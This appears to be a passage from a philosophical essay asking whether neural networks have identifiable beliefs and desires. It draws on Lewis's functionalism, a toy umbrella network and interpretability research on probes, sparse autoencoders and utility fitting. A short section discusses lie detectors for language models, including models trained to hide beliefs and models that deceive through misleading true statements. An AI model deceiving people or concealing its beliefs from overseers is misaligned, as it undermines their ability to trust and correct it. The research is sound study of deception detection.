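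Linear maps can also make a state look like a cause when it isn't one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Parasite Features*. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some feature, and moving the activation along a steering direction changes the output. An alignment map creates a parasite feature when it joins a discriminative direction to an unrelated steering direction.

Suppose the umbrella network has an extra hidden unit, w, that is 1 at weekends and 0 on weekdays, and that affects nothing else in the network. Let s be h₁ + h₂, so the network takes an umbrella when s is above 1.5. We choose an invertible linear map whose new coordinates include w and s − 2w. On a weekday with no clouds and no reward, both are 0. We swap in w = 1 from a weekend and leave s − 2w at 0. Converting back gives s = 2, so the network takes an umbrella. The map itself added 2 to s, which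 makes it look as if the network uses the day of the week.

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can do this perfectly if both directions exist and the inputs form tight groups that are far enough apart along the discriminative direction. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

They then found parasite features in two language models, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. For Pythia-1b, they made up a rule that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". English has no such rule, and the model doesn't follow it. Yet swapping the coordinate that separated the sentences by gender made the model favour the verb the rule required.

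The other example is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. To add 27 and 64, one can add 7 and 4 and carry a 1 to the tens. The researchers found a coordinate in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to store this carry, since swapping in its value from a sum with no carry tended to lower the answer by 10. But when they moved activations within the two adjusted coordinates, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For subject-verb agreement, the two directions could line up.

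Removing both coordinates reduced the model's accuracy on addition only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore doesn't seem to need the apparent carry, although other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a missing one.

A supposed desire that turned out to be a parasite feature would fail Lewis's definition, because it would not cause the network's ordinary behaviour. The ordinary meaning of "causes" would exclude it, even if it were linear. But we would have to know that the two directions are unrelated, and Sutter and colleagues admit that "unrelated" is hard to define for a neural network. They suggest one sign: the features are unrelated in the training data, as a subject's gender and a verb's number are in English. It is much less obvious which features should be unrelated to a network's desires.

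### Which changes of coordinates are harmless?

If a belief occupies a block of several coordinates, we can choose different axes for that block, and we would like to know when doing so changes what the block does. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, answer this for cases where someone has already divided the coordinates into blocks and matched each block to a concept. They prove that reversible changes inside a block preserve every such matching, and so does moving coordinates to new positions, as long as we keep track of which block each one belongs to. Any change that isn't a combination of these breaks at least one possible matching, though it may preserve a particular one.

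One of their examples replaces a pair of bits with one of the bits and a record of whether the two differ. The agreement network recodes the original network in the same way, except that g₂ records agreement instead of difference. In the original network, we can remove the belief and leave the desire alone by setting h₁ to 0. In the agreement network, we also have to change g₂, and its new value depends on the state the network is already in. On a cloudy day with a reward, (1, 1) has to become (0, 0), but on a cloudy day without one, (1, 0) has to become (0, 1).

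The two codings therefore differ in more than notation. But the theorem doesn't determine which coding contains the real desire, because it takes the blocks as given. If we had started with g₁ and g₂ as our blocks, the original network's variables would have been the awkward ones. The theorem is more useful for reducing the number of rival candidates, since those that differ only in the choice of axes within a block now count as the same.

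Zaghw and colleagues also tried moving edits between separately trained networks. They trained a reference network and ten others on artificial data made from two pairs of factors. Only four of the ten reproduced the data accurately enough to be included. In all four, an edit copied from the reference network had nearly the intended effect, with an error of at most 0.012 on a scale where 0 is perfect. The team had designed the networks to suit the data and used labelled examples to match blocks to factors, so the experiment doesn't show that researchers could find such blocks in a language model.

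### Short descriptions

Description length looks like a more general standard, because it could apply to single units, directions and curved regions. It would exclude a state that we can specify only by listing thousands of unrelated activations.

As with "green" and "grue", though, the result depends on the vocabulary. "h₂ = 1" and "h₁ = h₂" are equally short unless we have to write them with the network's own operations, which are weighted sums and thresholds. We have a reason to use that vocabulary, because it describes how the network calculates, but it gives the same results as before. Agreement has the longer description in the original network, and the reward setting has the longer one in the agreement network.

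Translating a description from one vocabulary to another adds only a fixed number of symbols, so the choice of vocabulary matters little when descriptions are very long. It can matter when the descriptions of two candidates differ in length by less than that number, as those of the reward setting and agreement do.

We also have to decide how much detail to include when describing the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) discusses two extremes. We could count the entire detailed calculation as its own interpretation, which no other calculation would share. Or we could draw a single box that turns inputs into outputs, which would fit every network with the same behaviour. The box is the shortest description, but it has no inner states, so it contains no beliefs or desires. We need a level of detail between these extremes, and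 we can't choose it by description length alone.

### Sparse features

A feature is sparse if it is usually absent. Any given sentence is about only a few of the things a text could be about, so a network with a separate state for each would have few of those states present at once. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use this sparsity to store more features than they have units, by giving each feature its own direction. Researchers look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that learns to rebuild activations by adding together a few directions from a long list called a dictionary.

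One advantage of sparsity over the other stand-ins is that it depends on how often things happen, not on how a network stores them. If clouds and rewards each occur independently on 10% of days, the two inputs agree on 82% of days and disagree on 18%. The reward setting is therefore sparser than agreement or disagreement in both umbrella networks.

But the sparsest dictionary may not contain the belief or the desire. In the original network, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) has one entry for the belief and one for the desire. Both are active on a cloudy day with a reward. If we add (1, 1) as a third entry, every day can be represented with at most one active entry. The entries then stand for "clouds only", "reward only" and "both", and none of them is active on every cloudy day. The result therefore depends on how many entries the researcher allows.

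The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in these values. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. They concluded that we should think of the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not as a full list of what the model uses.

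In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual features reappear across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2, and counted two features as the same if their directions were close enough. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. With ten times the usual amount of training, the second figure levelled off at around 8%. These numbers aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the models and dictionary sizes differed.

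Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed. The unstable features often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Their directions also tended to lie in the same lower-dimensional region in every run. In an artificial test, features that shared a plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while other features reappeared almost every time. Different runs had apparently produced different axes for the same plane. This fits the result about blocks and suggests that the plane is sometimes a better candidate than any one direction in it.

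A stable feature could still be the wrong one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the most common features and missed most of the rest. In GPT-2, too, stable features were active more than twice as often as unstable ones. A belief about something that rarely comes up might therefore be missing from every dictionary.

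Random baselines give another reason for caution. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real language models but kept some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These autoencoders scored about as well as ordinary ones on how easily their features could be explained (0.87 against 0.90) and how well they could be used to edit the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, instead randomized the language model, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They had another language model write explanations of the features and use them to predict when each feature would be active. In many cases, the predictions were about as accurate for randomized models as for trained ones. This may be because text is already sparse and even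 a random network preserves some of its structure. However, features from randomized models usually responded to one word or a few, while those from trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers.

Stability is a better test here. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomized GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, so a feature that recurs probably reflects something the model learned. But they applied each autoencoder to only one model, so the result doesn't show that another model would have learned the same thing.

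### What separately trained networks share

A state that appears in many separately trained networks is unlikely to be an accident of how one network stores information. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, neural networks store information in more similar ways as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some of the evidence for this was misleading. Common similarity scores go up when layers have more units, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which tends to give networks with more layers higher scores. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one network and measuring how much similarity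 remained by chance. After the correction, the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared. The same inputs were still close to each other in different networks, but how close they were differed.

To apply this measure to the umbrella networks, we can treat the activations as corners of a square. In the original network, the nearest neighbours of "no clouds, no reward" are "clouds only" and "reward only". In the agreement network, they are "reward only" and "clouds and reward". Each of the four situations shares one of its two nearest neighbours across the networks, so the overlap is 50%, less than the two-thirds we would expect from matching the situations at random. The two codings therefore differ on this measure, although the networks behave identically.

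*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that only local similarities survive. The paper takes the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs in each network and counts how many links two networks share. This compares the overall arrangement of the inputs without comparing distances. After the same correction, the overlap still generally increased with the networks' capacity, but the similarity weakened when the distances also had to match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains such disagreements by placing the different standards of similarity in a single mathematical ordering. It adds that the standards separately trained networks reliably meet depend on the networks' training procedure and objective.

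Agreement among trained networks about which inputs are neighbours gives some support to states that group similar inputs together. In the original network, the two situations with a reward are next to each other, while the two in which the inputs agree are at opposite corners. If most trained networks resembled this one, we would have a reason independent of our choice of coordinates to prefer the reward setting. But any network has many groups of neighbouring inputs, and two networks with the same arrangement would also share all their gerrymandered groups. We therefore can't identify which groups are beliefs from the similarity of whole layers.

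Sun and Toneva compare how two networks solve a particular task. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is close to 1 if there is no consistent difference and close to 0 if there always is.

The researchers first wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each algorithm. The four algorithms that sort the list had an average score of 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the two that count. They then looked at the task of working out which of two named people receives something. GPT-2 models had an average score of 0.73 with each other and Pythia models 0.92, but the average between the two families was only 0.13. This matches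 earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. A state that every Pythia model uses for this task might therefore have no counterpart in GPT-2, and whether it counts as recurrent would depend on which models we compare.

Recurrence across networks seems better justified than the other stand-ins, because a researcher's choice of coordinates in one network can't make a state appear in another. It doesn't prove that the state is natural, since networks that learn from similar text may pick up the same quirks. It is also likely to work better for beliefs than for desires. Networks that learn about the same world can be expected to develop similar beliefs about rain, but training can give them different goals. If only one of them has learned to stay dry, the others may lack the state we are looking for.

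## Testing a proposed belief or desire representation

An internal state could be sparse, linear or common to many networks without having anything to do with belief. Some researchers have searched language models for logical consistency, which is more specific to beliefs. Someone who believes that cats are mammals, for example, should not also believe that they aren't. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) based a search method on this idea, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It doesn't need anyone to label which statements are true.

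### Searching for consistent answers

CCS starts with a list of yes-or-no questions. The researchers write out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the activations each text produces. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the two groups don't differ merely because their texts end in different words.

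Next, they fit a linear probe that converts each activation into a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the text is true. Let p⁺ be the number for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and p⁻ the number for "Are cats mammals? No". Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part is 0 if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second part penalizes unconfident answers. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

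The loss stays the same if p⁺ and p⁻ change places, so it doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers corrected for bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by first showing them questions with wrong answers. This reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS was still 83.8% accurate. CCS seemed to have found what the model believed rather than just the answers it gave.

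### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions is consistent in this way, although Burns and colleagues had assumed that few features other than truth would be. If h is any way of sorting the questions into two groups, labelled 1 and 0, then a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss. Its two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both parts of the loss are 0. There are 2ⁿ ways to sort n questions, and each has a probe with zero loss.

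A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Given any probe, we can construct another that has the same loss but sorts the questions however we like. (The proof uses a version of the loss that treats numbers near 0 and near 1 alike.)

This is the problem of gerrymandered assignments again. The CCS loss works like a very short definition of belief that requires opposite answers to opposite statements but leaves out a belief's causes and effects.

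The theorems show only that these probes exist. Most of them might not be linear, and training might not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. In one experiment, they asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

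In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, which was positive or negative at random. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt asked for the topic of a text and described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers about companies. The prompt never stated her opinion of the text, but almost half the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers for companies while doing well on other topics. With a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat Alice's explicit opinion several times to get a similar effect.

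These probes may not even have detected Alice's opinion. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the prompt contains "positive" or "negative" once in her opinion and once in the proposed answer, so they might only detect whether the two words match. Coding 6 of the umbrella network raises a similar doubt, because its "desire" is a match between two units.

The consistency requirement also seems to have contributed little to the original results. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, made similar predictions to CCS. Once the researchers have removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", both methods apparently find the most prominent remaining difference, which may or may not be the one between true and false.

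### Do truth probes work on new statements?

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS probes on LLaMA 30b, using simple statements and their negations. The probes had low loss but were only 50–57% accurate. In two of the three layers examined, they had mostly learned to detect negation.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Azaria and Mitchell that trains probes on labelled statements. These probes classified 83% of a set of scientific statements correctly at the last layer, but only 41% of the statements' negations. Adding negated statements about companies and the original scientific statements to the training data raised accuracy on the negations only to 53%.

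More varied training data might help, but Levinstein and Herrmann think some rivals would remain. To label statements, researchers need clear, well-established facts, most of which are also widely believed and easy to check online. A probe for "true and easy to check online" would do well on such data. Requiring logical consistency wouldn't exclude this probe either, because the probability that a statement has both properties and the probability that it lacks at least one must add up to 1.

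*Correctness Is a Direction*, a 2026 paper on answer selection, still describes CCS as recovering a truth direction. Evidence on how well truth probes generalize is mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that they generalize well, while *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that generalization depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, rating the false ones as most likely to be true. These probes may have detected whether the things mentioned go together, as Paris and France do even in "Paris is not in France". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe also worked on negated statements.

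Role-play is another difficulty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses and found that many failed to identify falsehoods reliably, especially when true and false answers came from the same character. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' prediction that later methods would also confuse a model's own beliefs with those of people it simulates.

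Models whose beliefs we already know would help us check whether a probe detects beliefs. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to believe the opposite of what they say, and used their written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. When ordinary models were prompted to lie, all four lie detectors tested worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. A detector that read the models' reasoning was still fairly accurate, at 82%, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

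### Standards for a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, responded to these failures by proposing four requirements. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The representation should be mostly correct about things we would expect the model to know.
- **Coherence.** The beliefs should be roughly consistent, extend to logical combinations such as "A and B", and stay the same when we rephrase a statement.
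- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the representation should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model should use the representation as a belief when it decides what to output.

Accuracy and coherence alone are too weak as tests, since the probes that failed on negation had met one or the other on their original data. To explain why it also matters whether the model uses a representation, Levinstein and Herrmann, in an earlier paper, imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. This person could make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions, but those forecasts would not be the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle doesn't base his own investments on them. Similarly, a probe might extract accurate answers that play no part in the model's decisions.

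Three of these standards resemble the clauses of a role-based definition. Accuracy connects beliefs to the world, coherence connects them to each other, and use connects them to behaviour. Uniformity is more like naturalness, and Herrmann and Levinstein defend it mainly by arguing that a scattered representation would be of little use to us. They don't require that only one representation meet the standards, so even a perfect score would not be enough to satisfy Lewis's uniqueness clause.

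Use is the hardest standard to test because it depends on the model's goals. True beliefs help both a model whose goal is to inform people and one whose goal is to deceive them, but the two will say different things. We therefore need to know something about a model's desires to test whether it uses its beliefs.

### From beliefs to goals

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should try to identify a model's attitudes, not just the concepts it represents. Even if we find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And if we find that it represents the proposition that a war has started, we still don't know whether it believes this, wants it or is only supposing it. Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a system that would record a model's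 beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change.

Chalmers starts from Lewis's problem of working out what someone believes and wants from the physical facts about them. For a neural network, these facts would be its connection strengths, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus relevant facts about its surroundings. Two kinds of principle connect such facts to contents. According to information principles, a state represents what it correlates with under suitable conditions, while according to use principles, its content depends on the processing and behaviour it leads to. Chalmers thinks a complete theory will probably need both, since information works less well for abstract concepts and use often leaves the content indeterminate.

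Probes mainly detect what information a network's activations carry, but researchers can combine them with interventions that change those activations. Chalmers describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and others with a network trained to play the board game Othello. Using a probe, the researchers could identify from the activations which pieces were on which squares. When they changed the activation for a black piece to the one for a white piece, the network made moves that suited the altered board.

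This supports attributing something like a belief about the board, but it is less clear how to extend the method to goals. We can label training examples for a probe of whether a piece is black by looking at the board, but to label examples for a probe of what a model wants, we would already need to know what it wants in a range of cases.

A truth probe might miss how some kinds of deception depend on goals. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some language models can reliably deceive people with misleading statements that aren't false. To explain such a case, we would need to know both whether the model believes its statement and what it is trying to make people believe.

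### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

One could try to get labels for desires by asking models to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders.

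They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because a model's answers vary, they treated the utility of an outcome x as a random quantity with a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is then:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts the difference between the means into a probability, which is 0.5 when the means are equal and approaches 1 as x's mean rises further above y's. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%.

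Larger models' choices fitted this pattern better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues also report that models form internal representations of utility that they use to rank outcomes and make choices. A utility probe predicts the fitted utilities from a model's activations, so these utilities serve as the labels that Chalmers's problem seemed to rule out.

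Coherent answers are some evidence that models don't answer such questions at random. But coherence is as weak a test here as it was for CCS, because any fixed ranking avoids cycles. For example, a model that always chose the outcome whose description came first alphabetically would have perfectly coherent preferences.

Earlier criticisms by Levinstein and Herrmann are also relevant to these results. We usually test what people want by offering them something, but a language model can't receive what it is offered. Its answer also depends on the whole prompt, and Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no prompt can take a model outside the "language game" it is playing to reveal what it really thinks. Mazeika and colleagues say they rely mainly on stated preferences, not on what the models do to bring outcomes about.

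### Wanting something and believing that it is valuable

A model could answer these questions by working out which outcome most people would consider better. The utility probe would then detect a belief about what people value. This belief might not influence what the model does when it isn't answering such questions.

The umbrella network has a similar ambiguity. We have been calling h₂ = 1 the desire to stay dry. But we could also call it the belief that staying dry earns a reward, and say that the way the output unit works gives the network a permanent desire for rewards. The network takes an umbrella in the same situations on either account.

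Chalmers agrees that a desire's link to action is part of what makes it a desire. A belief that something is valuable doesn't lead to action by itself. For example, a chess player who knows which positions are good for White will try to reach them when playing White and avoid them when playing Black.

A belief that an outcome is valuable should affect the model's advice and its predictions of other people's choices, whatever goal the model has at the time. It should also change if the model learns that the outcome is less valuable than it thought. A desire for the outcome should affect what the model does to bring it about, including when the task doesn't mention value. If a model always wants whatever it believes to be valuable, though, the belief and the desire will normally change together. To distinguish them, we would have to intervene on only one of them.

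### How to test a candidate

We can combine these ideas into a procedure for testing any state that someone proposes as a belief or a desire.

We should first construct a rival variable that fits the existing data as well as the proposed one, and then find examples on which the two differ. For a belief, the rival might be what a character in the prompt thinks, or whether the statement contains a negation. For a desire, it might be what most people would prefer. This step excludes properties that only coincided with the right one in the original data. A proposed representation fails if, on the new examples, it tracks the rival variable or predicts the proposed one no better than chance.

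The next step is to repeat the search on a network of the same design with random connection strengths. This helps exclude features that come from the text or the probe's own calculations rather than from training. If the random network scores about as well, the original score is no longer evidence that the trained network learned the proposed state. The trained network may still have that state, but we would need other evidence for it.

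We should then test the probe in new situations, such as on unfamiliar subjects, rephrased statements and models that have learned to hide what they believe. The probe has to stay fixed, because refitting it might pick out a different state each time. This step rules out states that play the right role only in a narrow range of cases. A probe that fails may be no more accurate than chance or, as with negation in the early layers, may give reversed answers with high confidence.

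The last step is to change the belief and the desire inside the network, first separately and then together. Herrmann and Levinstein give an example that we can adapt. It is raining, the model doesn't want to get wet, and it can take an umbrella or a newspaper. We can change its belief about which of them keeps rain off better, and we can change its desire to stay dry into a desire to get wet. If we have found the right states, the results should be:

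| What we change | Item the model takes | Which item it says keeps rain off better | Route it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | umbrella | umbrella | sheltered |
| The belief | newspaper | newspaper | sheltered |
| The desire | newspaper | umbrella | open |
| Both | umbrella | newspaper | open |

The separate changes rule out information that the model stores but doesn't use, since changing it would have no effect. The joint change rules out a pair of states that simply make the model more likely to say "newspaper". Changing either state alone would produce the right item, but changing both would make "newspaper" even more likely instead of restoring the umbrella.

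We can distinguish the belief from the desire using the last two columns of results, because only the belief should affect the factual answer and only the desire should affect the route. The first column doesn't help, since both states have the same effect on the item. To rule out that the supposed desire is really a belief that staying dry is valuable, we could also ask whether people are generally better off dry. Changing the desire should not change that answer.

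If every change to one state also changes the other, the network may not have separate states for the two roles. Even perfect results would not decide between the 60% and 30% assignments, because both assignments predict the same choices after every such change.

### Testing the CCS state in Chinchilla

We can apply the procedure to a published candidate from the experiments on film reviews, the direction that CCS found in Chinchilla. The proposal is that this direction encodes the model's belief about whether a review is positive.

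With the ordinary prompts, the direction classified reviews well. When Farquhar and colleagues made Alice's opinion differ at random from the review's sentiment, CCS predicted her opinion. The method therefore fails at the first step. But they trained new probes on the altered prompts, so the result doesn't show that the direction from the ordinary prompts tracked the wrong variable. Testing that would require applying the original probe, without retraining it, to the prompts that include Alice.

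As a control, Farquhar and colleagues used probes with random settings on the trained model. This tests only whether fitting the probe helps. To test whether training the model helps, we would need to run CCS on an untrained copy of Chinchilla.

The evidence from new situations is mixed and comes from several models, so it tests the method more than this particular direction. Burns and colleagues found that CCS probes transferred between unrelated tasks and withstood misleading examples. Accuracy was close to chance on Levinstein and Herrmann's negated statements. In Chinchilla itself, accuracy on a set of difficult questions improved when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally, which shouldn't affect the model's beliefs about the answers.

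These experiments changed the prompts and observed the probes, so they don't show whether the model uses the state. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more relevant experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who moved activations along a supposed truth direction and checked whether a model's true-or-false answers got worse. That experiment tests only a belief. To test a belief and a desire together using the film reviews, we could ask the model whether to recommend a film to someone, and vary whether it wants to please or annoy that person. Changing either the supposed belief or the supposed desire alone should reverse the recommendation, and changing both should restore it.

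A probe trained on the correct labels still detected the reviews' sentiment when the prompts included Alice's opinion or the random words. Its direction would be a better candidate for the remaining steps, but it would have an advantage from the start because the researchers decided what it should detect when they chose the labels.

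## What to conclude when several candidates remain

Suppose two assignments of belief and desire still fit a network equally well after an investigator has applied every clause of the definition and run every test. We may then already know everything about the network's states. More research on the network won't help, so we have to decide what "belief" and "desire" refer to in such a case. This differs from a case Lewis described in a late paper on physics, where there is a fact that we can't discover. He imagined a theory that has only one actual realization but could have had others, and argued that we couldn't find out by observation which of the possible realizations is actual. (Schwarz, in *Lewis's argument for Humility*, finds every step of the argument puzzling.)

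### Lewis's changing view of ties

*How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) considers two answers to what a theory's terms name when the theory has several realizations. Rudolf Carnap held that they name the members of one realization, though nothing determines which. Lewis preferred to say that they name nothing, and his uniqueness clause has this result. But he wrote that if multiple realizations were inevitable, we could not reasonably dismiss the theories that have them. The exhaustive searches of small networks seldom found exactly one perfect mapping, which suggests that multiple realizations may be hard to avoid in neural networks.

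Lewis also suggested a test, which is to find out what people would say if they came to think that a theory had several realizations. Calling the theory false would support his answer, calling it true would support Carnap's, and being unable to decide would show that our linguistic conventions leave the matter open. If neuroscientists found two sets of brain states that fitted common-sense psychology equally well, it is hard to imagine people concluding that nobody had ever wanted anything, so the test seems to count against Lewis's early view.

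In his detective story of 1972, Lewis supposed that Green, White and Scarlet also did everything that the story attributes to X, Y and Z. He thought we would be most inclined to call the story false and say that the names refer to nobody. He added that the two trios might overlap, for example if the second were Green, Peacock and Scarlet. Peacock is then Y in both trios, but "Y" still names nobody, because under Lewis's definitions either all three names refer or none does.

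The 1972 paper also allows for small mistakes. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, the names should still refer to the people who did everything else. Lewis's rule is that the terms name the members of the nearest realization, if it is near enough and no other is equally near.

The rule that terms name the nearest realization of a theory can prevent ties that a looser theory would create. Coding 1 of the umbrella network satisfies all four clauses of the theory. Codings 3 and 6 each satisfy three, because one state in each has the wrong cause. If satisfying most of the clauses is enough, all three codings realize the theory, and "belief" and "desire" name nothing. If the terms name the nearest realization, they name the states in coding 1.

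In 1972, Lewis compared a name defined by a role that two states occupy to "the moon of Mars", which names nothing because Mars has two moons. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), he said it might be better to call such a name ambiguous in reference, and he leaned towards calling "the moon of Mars" ambiguous too.

*Naming the Colours* (Lewis 1997) takes a position between Lewis's early view and that of Katherine Bedard, who holds that reference is indeterminate when realizations tie. On this later view, if the realizations are different enough, the terms name nothing. If they are similar enough, it is indeterminate which realization the terms refer to. In intermediate cases, it is indeterminate which of these two verdicts is correct.

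Lewis considered a theory that says only that red typically causes the experience of red. Blue and the experience of blue fit this theory equally well, as does every other matching pair. He concluded that the theory needed more examples to tell the colours apart, such as the red of English pillar boxes, and did not accept any of the verdicts here. Any remaining indeterminacy would then concern only the exact boundaries between colours. But many people who use the word "red" don't know about English pillar boxes, so such facts can't be part of the common knowledge that gives the word its meaning. Similarly, we could distinguish two candidates for a network's desire by adding facts about its training, but those facts aren't part of what people ordinarily mean by "desire".

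### Four verdicts on the umbrella network

To compare the possible verdicts, we can drop the clause that the reward setting causes the desire to stay dry. Codings 1 and 6 then both fit the umbrella network. Under both, when h₁ is 1, the network believes it will rain, but they differ on when it wants to stay dry. The last three columns show whether "The network wants to stay dry" is true under three of the verdicts.

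| Clouds | Dryness rewarded | Desire in coding 1 | Desire in coding 6 | "Desire" names nothing | Reference is indeterminate | Any state in the role is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | absent | present | false | indeterminate | true |
| 1 | 0 | absent | absent | false | false | false |
| 0 | 1 | present | absent | false | indeterminate | true |
| 1 | 1 | present | present | false | true | true |

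On Lewis's early view, the sentence is always false, because it ascribes a state whose name refers to nothing. "The network believes that it will rain" is always false too, even though the two codings agree about the belief. But the network still takes an umbrella in the same situations as before. So if someone with this view reports that a network doesn't want something, the network may still act as if it does.

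If reference is indeterminate, a sentence is true when it is true on both codings, false when it is false on both, and neither otherwise. Philosophers call this method supervaluation. The codings agree about the belief, so the method preserves it, and it gives a definite answer about the desire in two of the four situations. Oddly, it is also true that the desire is either the state of h₂ being 1 or the state of h₁ and h₂ being equal, but it isn't true of either state that it is the desire.

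Role functionalism does not require a unique occupant, but each rival coding can add situations in which the network has the desire. For instance, when there are neither clouds nor a reward, the network counts as wanting to stay dry only because coding 6 fits. If we allow gerrymandered groupings, the network has no desires on Lewis's early view, and role functionalists may have to attribute far too many to it. Role functionalists therefore still need to answer the triviality arguments, for example by restricting how we may group states.

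Lewis had a different objection to role functionalism. He agreed that everyone in pain shares the property of being in some state that plays the role of pain. But he denied that this property is pain, because pain has effects and he thought the property was too disjunctive to cause anything. He compared citing it as a cause to saying that meat cooked because it was "either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora". Lewis instead identified pain separately for each kind of creature. That works when different states play the role in different networks, but not when one network contains both candidates.

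The remaining option is to say that the right attribution of beliefs and desires depends on what we want to explain, so more than one may be acceptable. This resembles the earlier proposal that a system implements a computation only relative to a way of labelling its states. The network wants to stay dry on a clear day without a reward relative to coding 6, but not relative to coding 1. These claims are compatible as long as we say which coding we are using. Coding 1 might be more useful for explaining how the reward setting affects the network, while either coding would do for predicting when it takes an umbrella. The drawback is that someone who asks what the network wants, without having a particular explanation in mind, doesn't get an answer.

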